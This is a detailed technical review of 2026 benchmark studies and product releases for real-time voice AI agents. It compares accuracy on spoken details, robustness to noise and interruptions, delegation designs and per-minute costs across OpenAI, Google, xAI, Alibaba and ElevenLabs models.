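The simulated caller is more helpful than many real ones. It spells accurately when asked and always corrects a wrong read-back.

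Ray and Barres ran every task under three conditions: an ordinary call; one with heavy noise, muffling and gaps in the sound; and one in which the caller interrupts and restarts sentences. They also compared two prompts. In the freer one, they told the agent that the record must be exactly right and suggested checking letter by letter when unsure, but let the agent decide. The scripted one required spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming before every submission. With 200 tasks and four model configurations, this came to 4,800 calls.

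The table shows how many of the 200 tasks each configuration got right under all three conditions.

| Model and effort | Freer prompt | Scripted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 15% | 45.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, xhigh | 20% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 13.5% | 37% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 41% | 54% |

A text version of the agent completed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty lies in the speech and not in understanding the job.

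The script improved results in every configuration but added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. This is good evidence for OpenAI's advice to read names and codes back, and for putting the procedure in the prompt instead of relying on the model to decide when to use it. Extra reasoning made no clear difference. GPT-Realtime-2 did slightly better at xhigh effort than at minimal with the freer prompt and slightly worse with the script, but both differences are small enough to be chance. More effort did raise the score in Artificial Analysis's run of τ-Voice, perhaps because those tasks also involve policies and tools.

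A single call is a poor guide to reliability. With the freer prompt, GPT-Realtime-2 at xhigh got 44.5% of the values right on an ordinary call, more than twice the share it got right under all three conditions. Noise and interruptions explain only part of this gap. Ray and Barres also ran the scripted version three times, all under ordinary conditions. The success rates were similar, at 74.5%, 75.5% and 77%, but only 103 of the 200 tasks succeeded every time. Another 86 succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and 11 always failed. When noisy and interrupted calls replaced two of the three ordinary ones, the number of tasks that always succeeded fell to 77.

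#### Why the agents got details wrong

At xhigh effort, the value GPT-Realtime-2 first logged was wrong 69% of the time. The model checked 66% of these wrong values with the caller, but it also checked 50% of the correct ones, so it was only moderately good at picking out doubtful values. Only 27% of the wrong values it checked ended up correct, even though the caller was ready to spell out the answer. Ray and Barres describe agents that stuck to a mistake or made up a replacement instead of finishing the correction.

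Across the models, agents corrected 35% of their initial errors when they both read the value back and asked for a spelling, 26% when they only read it back, 24% when they only asked for a spelling, and 10% when they did neither. The agents chose when to check, so they may have checked harder values more often, in which case these figures understate the benefit of checking.

Two reviewers examined 90 failed calls and blamed the agent for 81. They attributed 42 of those to transcription errors, 16 to faulty reasoning, 6 to turn detection and 2 to invented information, and could not agree on the cause of the other 15.

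The kind of information mattered a great deal. These are the success rates under all three conditions with the freer prompt, pooled across OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models:

| Information | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Codes | 25% |
| Property names | 18% |
| Postal addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Invented names | 3% |
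| Medicines | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers follow a fixed format, which limits what the caller could have said. Medicines also come from a limited list, but the agents didn't have that list. A clinic could give its agent a tool that searches it, though Ray and Barres didn't test this.

In calls with three fields, the agents got 75% of the fields right but completed only 53% of the calls, because one wrong field failed the whole call. When software checked each field before the agent moved on and let it retry, the success rate for calls with several fields rose from 64% to 82%. A business can do the same where it has data to check against. For example, it could look up a postcode in an address database, but it has no such check for a new customer's email address.

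The success rate did not measurably change when callers said "zed" instead of "zee", restarted a spelling halfway through, corrected a slip or mispronounced words, but the mispronunciations made calls 26 seconds longer.

The test covers only English. The simulated caller received the agent's words as text, so it could not mishear details the agent read back. About 2% of GPT-Realtime-2's utterances contained a clear speech defect, such as a clipped or mispronounced word, that might have misled a human caller.

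### Noise, interruptions and the television

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,825 simulated phone calls with five commercial systems. The OpenAI models were GPT-Realtime-2.1 and its mini version, not GPT-Realtime-2.

Most of the calls went to a bank, an insurer, a travel platform, a healthcare provider or a delivery company, and all were over a degraded line. In a sixth setting, the agent guided a pedestrian through a city. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43% of the tasks on average across the six settings, ranging from 20% in banking to 67% in travel. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 averaged 49%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 40%, the mini 19% and Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic 1%.

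Only the city calls allow a comparison of clean and degraded lines. The agent has a map and the walker's approximate position, but no tool for finding out which way the walker is facing. If the pharmacy is to the east, the agent has to work out whether that means "keep going" or "turn around". The agent passes only if the walker is at the destination when the call ends and has taken a route no more than a third longer than the shortest one. Both lines have the compressed sound of an ordinary phone call. The degraded line adds noise, muffling and gaps, and the walker also interrupts and says things like "mm-hmm".

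Each system made 45 calls on each line, with these successes:

| System | Clean line | Degraded line |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 19 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 21 | 22 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | 6 | 4 |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 0 | 0 |

GPT-Realtime-2.1's success rate fell from 31% to 20% on the degraded line, but Grok's rose by the same number of calls, and either change could be due to chance. The degraded line had both noise and interruptions, so the results can't separate their effects. Most failed calls on both lines ran out of time after 20 simulated minutes.

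The team behind VAmoS Bench produced clearer evidence on noise. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, ran 14 voice systems, including both GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Realtime-2.1, through 4,200 calls to a fictional electricity company. They varied the kind of background sound. Across all 14 systems, the agents completed the following share of calls:

| Background sound | Calls completed |
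|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Background voices did measurable harm, unlike traffic noise. With a television on, nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of the calls, even though Meyer and colleagues set the background sound to only 0.3% of a reference level for the energy of speech. In the call logs, agents treated the broadcast as the customer's speech, answered it, or cancelled their own replies because of it.

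GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Realtime-2.1 might have done better with a different setup. The researchers ran them without noise reduction, and the agents' 16 tools included nothing like "wait_for_user", a tool OpenAI recommends so that the model can ignore background speech.

### Billing calls with several requests

Each caller to the electricity company makes two to four requests. For example, a caller asks whether paperless billing is on and then asks to switch it on. The agent has to verify the caller's identity, report the current setting, read out the email address on file, wait for the caller to confirm it, and only then make the change.

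A language model checks each call's transcript and tool-call record against a list of requirements, and the call fails if the agent misses any of them. Meyer and colleagues excluded 402 calls invalidated by faults in the test itself, such as the simulated caller hanging up too early.

GPT-Realtime-2 completed 33.6% of the remaining calls and GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 37.9%. Their margins of error overlap widely, so this direct comparison gives no clear evidence that the July update helped. The best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, completed 44.7%. GPT-Realtime-2's success rate fell from 62% for two requests to 37% for three and 29% for four. Meyer and colleagues selected the longer tasks separately, so some of the decline may reflect harder requests rather than the number of them.

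The two Realtime models were also the most expensive of the 14 systems. GPT-Realtime-2 cost 61 cents per call and GPT-Realtime-2.1 cost 63 cents, while the three systems with the best completion rates cost 19 to 21 cents. Per *successful* call, the two Realtime models cost $1.62 to $1.72, and those three systems cost about 47 cents. The researchers took the OpenAI costs from OpenAI's bill, so these figures are a useful check on estimates from price lists. A simpler agent would cost less, because the one tested had 16 tools and a long billing policy, which meant resending a lot of text with every reply.

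The simulated caller declared its goal met in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed in 1,122 of them (54%). A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't tell whether the agent recorded the right amount, or anything at all. A shop that relies on post-call satisfaction surveys could therefore miss many of its agent's mistakes until customers receive the wrong bill or parcel.

The agents followed the rule against using or revealing account information before verification in 99% of the calls, but made exactly the required account changes in only 55%.

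### Doing several jobs at once

The most detailed comparison of GPT-Realtime-2 with its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, appeared in November in *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Tencent. It tested five voice agents on 140 English cases without background noise, with GPT-Realtime-2 set to high effort. In many cases the user makes five requests at once, and the simulated tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds to return results. The calls take 90 seconds in total if run one at a time, or about 60 in parallel.

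GPT-Realtime-2 always called the tools in parallel, while GPT-Realtime-1.5 always called them one at a time. On these requests, GPT-Realtime-2 started a tool after 5 seconds on average, compared with 37 for the older model, and announced results sooner after they came in. It used all the right tools with the right details on the first attempt in 86% of cases, up from 64%.

It was much worse at changing its plans for reporting the results:

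| What the user does | What the agent should do | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to hear one result first | Report it first | 95% | 10% |
| Withdraws a request | Leave out that result | 90% | 95% |
| Adds a request | Report the extra result | 100% | 95% |
| Asks the agent to pause a report | Resume the report later | 80% | 5% |
| Asks a question during a report | Answer, then resume the report | 30% | 0% |

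He and colleagues used 20 cases for each row, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 16 successes to 1 after a pause is unlikely to be due to chance. Their prompt explicitly told the agents to resume. Each report contained five items, and GPT-Realtime-2 left out about 80% of the information. A traveller who asked "Does that include breakfast?" after the first of five hotels might get an answer but never hear about the other four.

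One possible cause is that the record of the conversation still included speech that the app never played. But GPT-Realtime-1.5 ran through the same API and usually resumed after a pause, so the test software is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Parallel tool calls don't explain why GPT-Realtime-2 ignored the user's priorities, because Google's Gemini 3.8 Live also made its calls in parallel and reported the urgent result first in 75% of the cases.

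### Alibaba's comparison

GPT-Realtime-2 looks weakest against a rival in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, a paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team compares it with the team's own voice model. The team tested GPT-Realtime-2 at low effort, OpenAI's default, so the results are relevant to developers who keep that setting, but they don't show GPT-Realtime-2's best performance.

| Test | GPT-Realtime-2 | Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime |
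|---|---|---|
| Adapted τ-Voice: tasks completed | 43.8% | 82.0% |
| SpeechFCEval: spoken requests that need a tool | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| EVA-Bench: business calls that passed for accuracy | 50.4% | 47.7% |
| Full-Duplex-Bench-v3: tasks passed | 56% | 54% |
| Replied to background speech (lower is better) | 72% | 13% |
| Replied when the user spoke to someone else (lower is better) | 60% | 3% |
| Carried on speaking after "mm-hmm" | 92% | 97% |

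The largest gap is on τ-Voice, but Alibaba's Qwen team changed the test. In its version, the agent and customer can't speak at the same time, and the agent answers in text. The team warns that its scores aren't comparable with the official ones, so GPT-Realtime-2's 43.8% at low effort doesn't show that it did better than at high effort, where Artificial Analysis measured 39.8%.

The overall scores also seem to use two kinds of average. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 43.0% of the retail tasks, 56.0% of the airline tasks and 32.5% of the telecoms tasks. The simple average is 43.8%, which matches the published figure, but there are more than twice as many retail tasks as airline ones. If each task counts equally, as it appears to for Qwen's 82.0%, the result is:

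(49 + 28 + 37) / (114 + 50 + 114) = 41.0%

This slip favours OpenAI's model, so it doesn't explain Qwen's lead. Qwen's training may explain some of it. The Qwen team trained its model in simulated businesses much like those in τ-Voice, each with tools, a database, written policies and a scripted customer. It removed training material that overlapped with the tests, but practice on similar exercises would still help. The two models scored about the same on EVA-Bench and Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, which other groups designed and the Qwen team changed less.

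The paper's score of 93.3% for GPT-Realtime-2 on Big Bench Audio is also hard to interpret. It would be impressive at low effort, but Artificial Analysis published the same score at medium effort, so the Qwen team may have taken the number from there.

The results on background voices are more convincing because they fit what Meyer and colleagues found with the television. GPT-Realtime-2 replied to most of the speech that wasn't meant for it. But it handled "mm-hmm" well, which supports Artificial Analysis's high score for turn-taking. It did far better than GPT-Realtime-1.5, which scored 6% on a mixture of such sounds in τ-Voice.

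Lin and colleagues' Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 tests models with human recordings. GPT-Realtime-2 passed 56% of the tasks, compared with 60% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. The difference is four recordings, too few to show a decline. The use of preambles changed far more, as GPT-Realtime-2 used a filler phrase in every reply, whereas GPT-Realtime-1.5 had used a preamble in 17% of its replies.

GPT-Realtime-2's replies were also much longer. In the Qwen team's Chinese conversations, they averaged 177 characters, compared with 53 for Qwen's model. Longer replies take more time to hear and cost more.

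### Where the studies agree and conflict

Details spoken over the phone were a weak point across the studies. Ray and Barres found this with GPT-Realtime-2, and Bhosale and colleagues calculated that the five systems they tested got about one word in six wrong overall when callers gave identifying details such as account numbers. Success was also inconsistent in every study that repeated tasks. In Bhosale and colleagues' calls, GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of completing the same task three times in a row was 21%.

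Versions of Grok Voice Think Fast had the highest overall success rates in the tests by Ray and Barres, Bhosale and colleagues, and Meyer and colleagues. Grok also beat GPT-Realtime-2 in Artificial Analysis's run of τ-Voice in May, so its lead at completing tasks doesn't depend on one benchmark.

The studies conflict over which model makes fewer recognition errors. In τ-Elicitation, Grok's first attempt at a value was wrong 42% of the time and GPT-Realtime-2's was wrong 69% of the time. In Bhosale and colleagues' calls, GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest word error rate on identifying details, at 10.4%, while the version of Grok used in τ-Elicitation had a rate of 14.4%. This would fit OpenAI's claim that the July update improved the recognition of letters and digits. But the difference may come from the tests, because τ-Elicitation includes medicines and invented names and counts a value as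 wrong if a single character is off. In Bhosale and colleagues' calls, the mini's error rate was 20.2%, about twice the full model's, which is a reason for caution about using it to take phone orders, despite any savings.

The simulated caller can change a score as much as the choice of voice agent. Bhosale and colleagues kept GPT-Realtime-2.1 as the agent and had three language models write the caller's lines. The agent completed 27%, 38% or 58% of the tasks, depending on the caller. A gap of a few points between two agents in different studies is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

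Turn detection can have a similar effect. At the default sensitivity, some of Bhosale and colleagues' synthetic callers were too quiet for the software to detect, and one got no response in any of 27 sessions. Making detection more sensitive largely solved the problem. Meyer and colleagues kept the less sensitive setting for GPT-Realtime-2, and the television still disrupted their calls. A more sensitive setting would probably pick up more of the broadcast, so developers need to test any change with both quiet callers and noisy rooms.

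## Models that listen while they speak, July to November 2026

GPT-Realtime-2 depends on a separate turn detector, which developers have to adjust. GPT-Live, the voice system that OpenAI put into ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, doesn't need one. Its voice model is full duplex, so it processes the user's audio even while it is talking.

According to OpenAI, GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. If a customer pauses halfway through an order number, it can stay quiet or say "mhmm". If it starts speaking too early, it can stop when the customer continues.

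OpenAI released two versions, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. Neither supported video or screen sharing at launch, and OpenAI warned that the voice might have a foreign accent or lack fluency in some languages.

### A second model for hard questions

When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, the voice model in GPT-Live passes it to a separate model and keeps talking until the answer comes back. OpenAI calls this delegation, and it calls the separate model the backend. At launch the backend was GPT-5.5, then the most advanced model OpenAI sold.

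GPT-Realtime-2 reasons during its own turn, so the caller hears nothing except a preamble until it finishes reasoning. GPT-Live's design is closer to the pair of models that Ao and colleagues built, in which a small model speaks while a larger one reasons. This design also lets OpenAI upgrade the reasoning model behind ChatGPT's voice without retraining the part that talks.

The voice model can't cover a long delay indefinitely, so OpenAI also had to make the backend fast. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server opens a session with the reasoning model as soon as the conversation starts and loads the context before anyone asks a hard question. Audio travels on a separate path, so a slow database search doesn't delay the speech.

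The record of a long call eventually outgrows the context window. Shortening it takes time because the model then has to process the shortened version from the beginning. GPT-Live's servers do this on a second copy of the model while the first keeps talking, and switch over when the copy is ready. By default, GPT-Realtime-2's server drops the oldest messages instead.

Delegation brings back one weakness of the cascade. The backend works from text, which may contain transcription errors, and doesn't automatically receive any audio. If a customer asks "Did you send the *blue* jacket?", the voice model receives the stress on "blue" and could use it when phrasing the answer, but the backend might look up the delivery date when the customer wanted to know the colour.

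### One change of mind, handled two ways

Suppose a customer phones the clothes shop to book a fitting and asks which times are free on Thursday. The shop's calendar takes four seconds to respond, and after two seconds the customer says, "Actually, make it Friday." OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* uses a similar change of date as its example.

With GPT-Realtime-2, the call might go like this:

1. The API waits for half a second of silence after the question. The model says "I'll check Thursday" and requests a calendar search.
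2. The customer mentions Friday. The API detects speech and cancels whatever the model is still saying or working out.
3. The Thursday search carries on in the shop's software, which adds the result to the conversation.
4. After another half second of silence, the model starts a new turn and requests a search for Friday.
5. The result arrives, the model runs again, and the customer hears the times for Friday.

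With GPT-Live:

1. The voice model delegates the question, and the backend requests a search for Thursday. Meanwhile the voice model asks what the fitting is for.
2. The customer talks over this question to ask for Friday. The voice model stops, says "Friday, sure" and delegates the change.
3. The Thursday search is still running, because an interruption stops only the speech. The shop's software records Friday as the current request and gives the task a new version number.
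4. The Thursday result arrives with the old number, so the software ignores it.
5. The backend returns the times for Friday, and the voice model puts them into its own words.

The second customer gets an immediate reaction, but not necessarily a faster answer, since both calls need a Friday search that takes four seconds.

Either agent could also book Thursday after the customer has changed the request. OpenAI advises developers to check, just before any booking, that the date, time and customer's confirmation still match the latest request. If the Thursday booking has already gone through, the software should look up its status before trying to book anything else.

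GPT-Live gives developers more to keep track of here, because the conversation and the backend work run independently. OpenAI warns that the voice model can say "I'm checking that" when no backend work has started. It also notes in its delegation guide that a finished backend response doesn't mean the user heard the answer. The shop's own software has to keep the record of what was booked, since GPT-Live may shorten its record of the conversation during the call.

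### GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1.1 in the API

Developers got access to GPT-Live-1 on 10 September 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists better handling of interruptions and background noise, support for phone calls, and more voices. Developers can also set the agent's tone and pace in the prompt and supply keywords, which GPT-Realtime-Whisper doesn't accept.

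Developers choose the backend. In the simpler arrangement, OpenAI runs the backend model and passes the conversation to it. OpenAI suggests starting with GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and trying GPT-6 Sol for harder tasks. Developers can instead connect a model or agent they already run, including one from another company. This takes more work because their software has to collect the transcripts and send the customer's request to the backend, but the software can also check or edit a result before the voice model receives it.

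OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* gives a knowledge cutoff of 31 July 2025, ten months later than GPT-Realtime-2's. Accounts on the lowest paid tier can run 25 sessions at once, and accounts on the highest tier can run 500.

Three customers described their experience at the API launch:

- Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Learners often stop to search for a word, so this is a demanding use, but OpenAI describes the evaluations as early and doesn't say which older systems Speak used for comparison.
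- Yelp reported "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" for its phone agent, without a number. It also noticed that callers spoke in fuller sentences.
- Tony Stoyanov, whose company's agents talk to patients, said that replacing a cascade had removed 23,000 lines of code, or 80% of the code base.

A developer who already uses GPT-Realtime-2 shouldn't expect Stoyanov's saving, because they have no chain of models to remove and the move adds a second model with its own prompt. Under OpenAI's migration guide, developers put speaking style and delegation rules in one prompt and the procedures for each task in the other, then check the two for contradictions.

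GPT-Live-1.1 followed on 19 November, after five weeks as the voice model for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers. *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, lists better pronunciation and recognition across languages, and a voice and accent that stay more consistent when the speaker switches languages. *OpenAI开放GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the model follows instructions better.

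Both reports also repeat OpenAI's claim that the new model handles letters and digits more reliably, but neither gives an error rate. OpenAI made the same claim about GPT-Realtime-2.1 in July. A developer whose app takes order codes by phone would have to test the claim, ideally with a method like Ray and Barres's.

### OpenAI's evidence for full duplex

For the ChatGPT launch, OpenAI had people hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and with Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's earlier turn-based system. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*, reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 75.5, which apparently means people preferred it about three times out of four. This is useful evidence because the people having a conversation are the ones who can judge whether it feels natural. But the test didn't include GPT-Realtime-2,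 so it doesn't show how much developers using that model would gain from GPT-Live.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-Live-1, at high reasoning effort, scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. Most of that improvement presumably comes from GPT-5.5, which does the reasoning, so a turn-based voice model that also used GPT-5.5 might have gained nearly as much.

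In September OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, so GPT-Realtime-2.1 can have scored at most 70% in OpenAI's version of the tests. But Artificial Analysis gave GPT-Realtime-2 more than 95% on Conversational Dynamics, a measure taken from the same series that covers how a model handles pauses, interruptions and the like.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's test covers more situations. OpenAI's announcement describes reactions to background speech and to remarks meant for someone else, both of which GPT-Realtime-2 handled badly in the Qwen team's tests. If the gain comes mainly from these situations, GPT-Live-1 could do much better than GPT-Realtime-2.1 in a room with a television on, but only slightly better in a quiet one. OpenAI also reported large gains in how soon the agent replies after the user finishes speaking.

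GPT-Live-1 ranked first on Tau3, a set of spoken customer-service tasks in the same three industries as τ-Voice. OpenAI had paired it with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. Older speech-to-speech models lagged far behind text models on such tasks, so the result is evidence that delegation helps, but the voice model's contribution is hard to separate from Astra's.

To get this result, OpenAI used Astra as the backend for the customer-service tasks and a cheaper model, Terra, for requests with hesitations and corrections. In its guide, however, OpenAI advises developers to start with Luna. At the discounted Flex rates in OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, Astra costs 100 times as much per token as Luna. An agent built on Luna may well complete fewer tasks than the agent that came first.

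### Paying by the minute

GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1.1 cost $0.05 a minute, billed by the second, plus the cost of the backend and its tools. Since November, developers have also been able to use a standby mode. After a silence of 5 to 60 seconds, a length the developer sets, the model stops computing but keeps the connection open, and the price falls to $0.02 a minute until someone speaks.

The earlier ten-minute call, with 20 exchanges and no long silences, would cost 50 cents with GPT-Live-1.1. Suppose the voice model delegates five times, and each time the backend takes in 3,000 tokens and produces 500, including its reasoning. With GPT-6 Astra, this adds:

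15,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 + 2,500 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.275

The call then costs about 78 cents. With Luna, the backend would add less than a cent.

OpenAI usually doesn't charge for silence with the GPT-Realtime models, so the cost comparison depends on how much of a session is silent. The table also includes a ten-minute session with only eight exchanges, or four minutes of speech. The table leaves out backend and reasoning costs and assumes that caching works.

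| Ten-minute session | GPT-Live-1.1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of speech | $0.50 | $0.69 | $0.23 |
| Four minutes of speech, no standby | $0.50 | $0.26 | $0.08 |
| Four minutes of speech, with standby | At least $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.08 |

GPT-Live-1.1 is therefore cheaper than GPT-Realtime-2.1 for a busy phone line, but more expensive for an assistant left on in a kitchen while someone cooks. The mini is the cheapest option wherever it is good enough for the job.

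### ElevenLabs' case for the cascade

OpenAI presents full duplex as the third stage in a progression, after cascades and turn-based speech-to-speech models. In its July announcement, it describes cascades as slow and stilted, and says they lose information between models. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and transcription, released two models on 20 October 2026 that cast doubt on at least the claim that cascades are slow and stilted.

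*Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) describes each Eleven Realtime model as a complete cascade of speech recognition, turn-taking, a language model and speech synthesis. ElevenLabs calls them speech-to-speech models because they take in audio and produce audio, though text still passes between the stages. Version 1 Mini is for cheap, natural conversation, and version 1 Max is for customer support and other multi-step work.

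Kim accepts that cascades used to be slower, and attributes this to delays at each handover and to parts that weren't tuned to work together. Developers had to do that tuning themselves, including setting how long the agent should wait after a pause. ElevenLabs did it for them and kept the text at every stage, which makes mistakes easier to trace and lets software apply guardrails or remove personal details.

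The evidence comes from Artificial Analysis's tests, as Kim reports them. The last column gives GPT-Realtime-2's results on the same tests, as Artificial Analysis listed them in early December.

| | Eleven Realtime v1 Max | Eleven Realtime v1 Mini | GPT-Realtime-2, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 98.8% | 75.9% | 96.6% |
| Time to first audio | 0.57 s | 0.62 s | 1.14 s |
| Pauses, turns and interruptions | 94.1% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
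| Rating in blind live calls | 998 | 988 | 943 |
| Live tasks with correct tool use | 87.1% | 60.3% | 89.8% |

Max started speaking in half the time GPT-Realtime-2 took and answered more of the logic puzzles correctly. This is strong evidence that a cascade needn't be slow. Mini was nearly as quick as Max but did far worse than GPT-Realtime-2 on the puzzles and tool use. The other differences are small, and Max's higher rating in the blind calls could be due to chance.

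None of these tests measures what OpenAI says a cascade loses. Big Bench Audio's questions have the same answer however the speaker stresses them, so an agent that ignored tone could still get 98.8%. Kim gives no result for a case like the blue jacket. The interruption scores also can't settle the argument with GPT-Live, because OpenAI's 30-point gain seems to come from a different mix of situations.

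Developers who use GPT-Realtime-2 can try Eleven Realtime by changing only the address and the model name in their code, because ElevenLabs copied the format of OpenAI's Realtime API. Eleven Realtime works only over a WebSocket, so an app that uses WebRTC needs more changes. GPT-Live doesn't work through the Realtime API's voice-agent connection, so OpenAI's own customers have to adapt their software to use it.

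### Which OpenAI model for which job

OpenAI calls GPT-Live-1 its "premier model for natural, expressive voice conversations" but recommends other models for some purposes. The table combines the advice in OpenAI's guides with its November prices.

| Job | OpenAI's suggestion | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Natural conversation, with a separate model for hard tasks | GPT-Live-1 or GPT-Live-1.1 | $0.05 a minute plus the backend |
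| Reasoning and tool use within the voice model | GPT-Realtime-2 or GPT-Realtime-2.1 | By token |
| Quick speech without reasoning | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | By token |
| Live translation | GPT-Realtime-Translate | $0.034 a minute |
| Live transcription | GPT-Live-Transcribe | $0.017 a minute |
| Answers that software must approve first | A cascade | Depends on its parts |

OpenAI's November price list still includes only one of the three May models, GPT-Realtime-Translate. It has GPT-Realtime-2.1 and GPT-Live-Transcribe in place of the other two. OpenAI says GPT-Live can also translate live, but the price list names GPT-Realtime-Translate for that job.

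Some tasks depend on the sound itself. When the shop's agent phones a customer about a late parcel, it may reach voicemail and need to wait for the beep before leaving a message. GPT-Live's voice model receives the beep, but its backend doesn't. OpenAI suggests sending a copy of the call to a separate Realtime session that only reports whether a person or a machine has answered. That session should be able to revise its result, because a recorded greeting can start with a short "hello" that sounds like a person. The developer pays for both sessions while they overlap.

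Developers may also want to stay with GPT-Realtime-2 because it accepts images, such as a photograph of a damaged parcel. GPT-Live accepts only audio and text, so the developer has to send the photograph to a backend that can process images and pass a description back. LiveKit, whose software connects apps to voice models, lists two further restrictions. GPT-Live can't return text alone, so a company can't have another firm's synthesiser speak the replies. Developers also can't change or delete earlier parts of the conversation, which makes it harder to prevent an old address from confusing the agent.

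The case for switching to GPT-Live is even weaker for a simple order line that already works. GPT-Realtime-2 needs one prompt and one model, and its API signals when each reply is complete. GPT-Live doesn't send that signal, so an app has to work out from its own audio player whether the agent is still talking.
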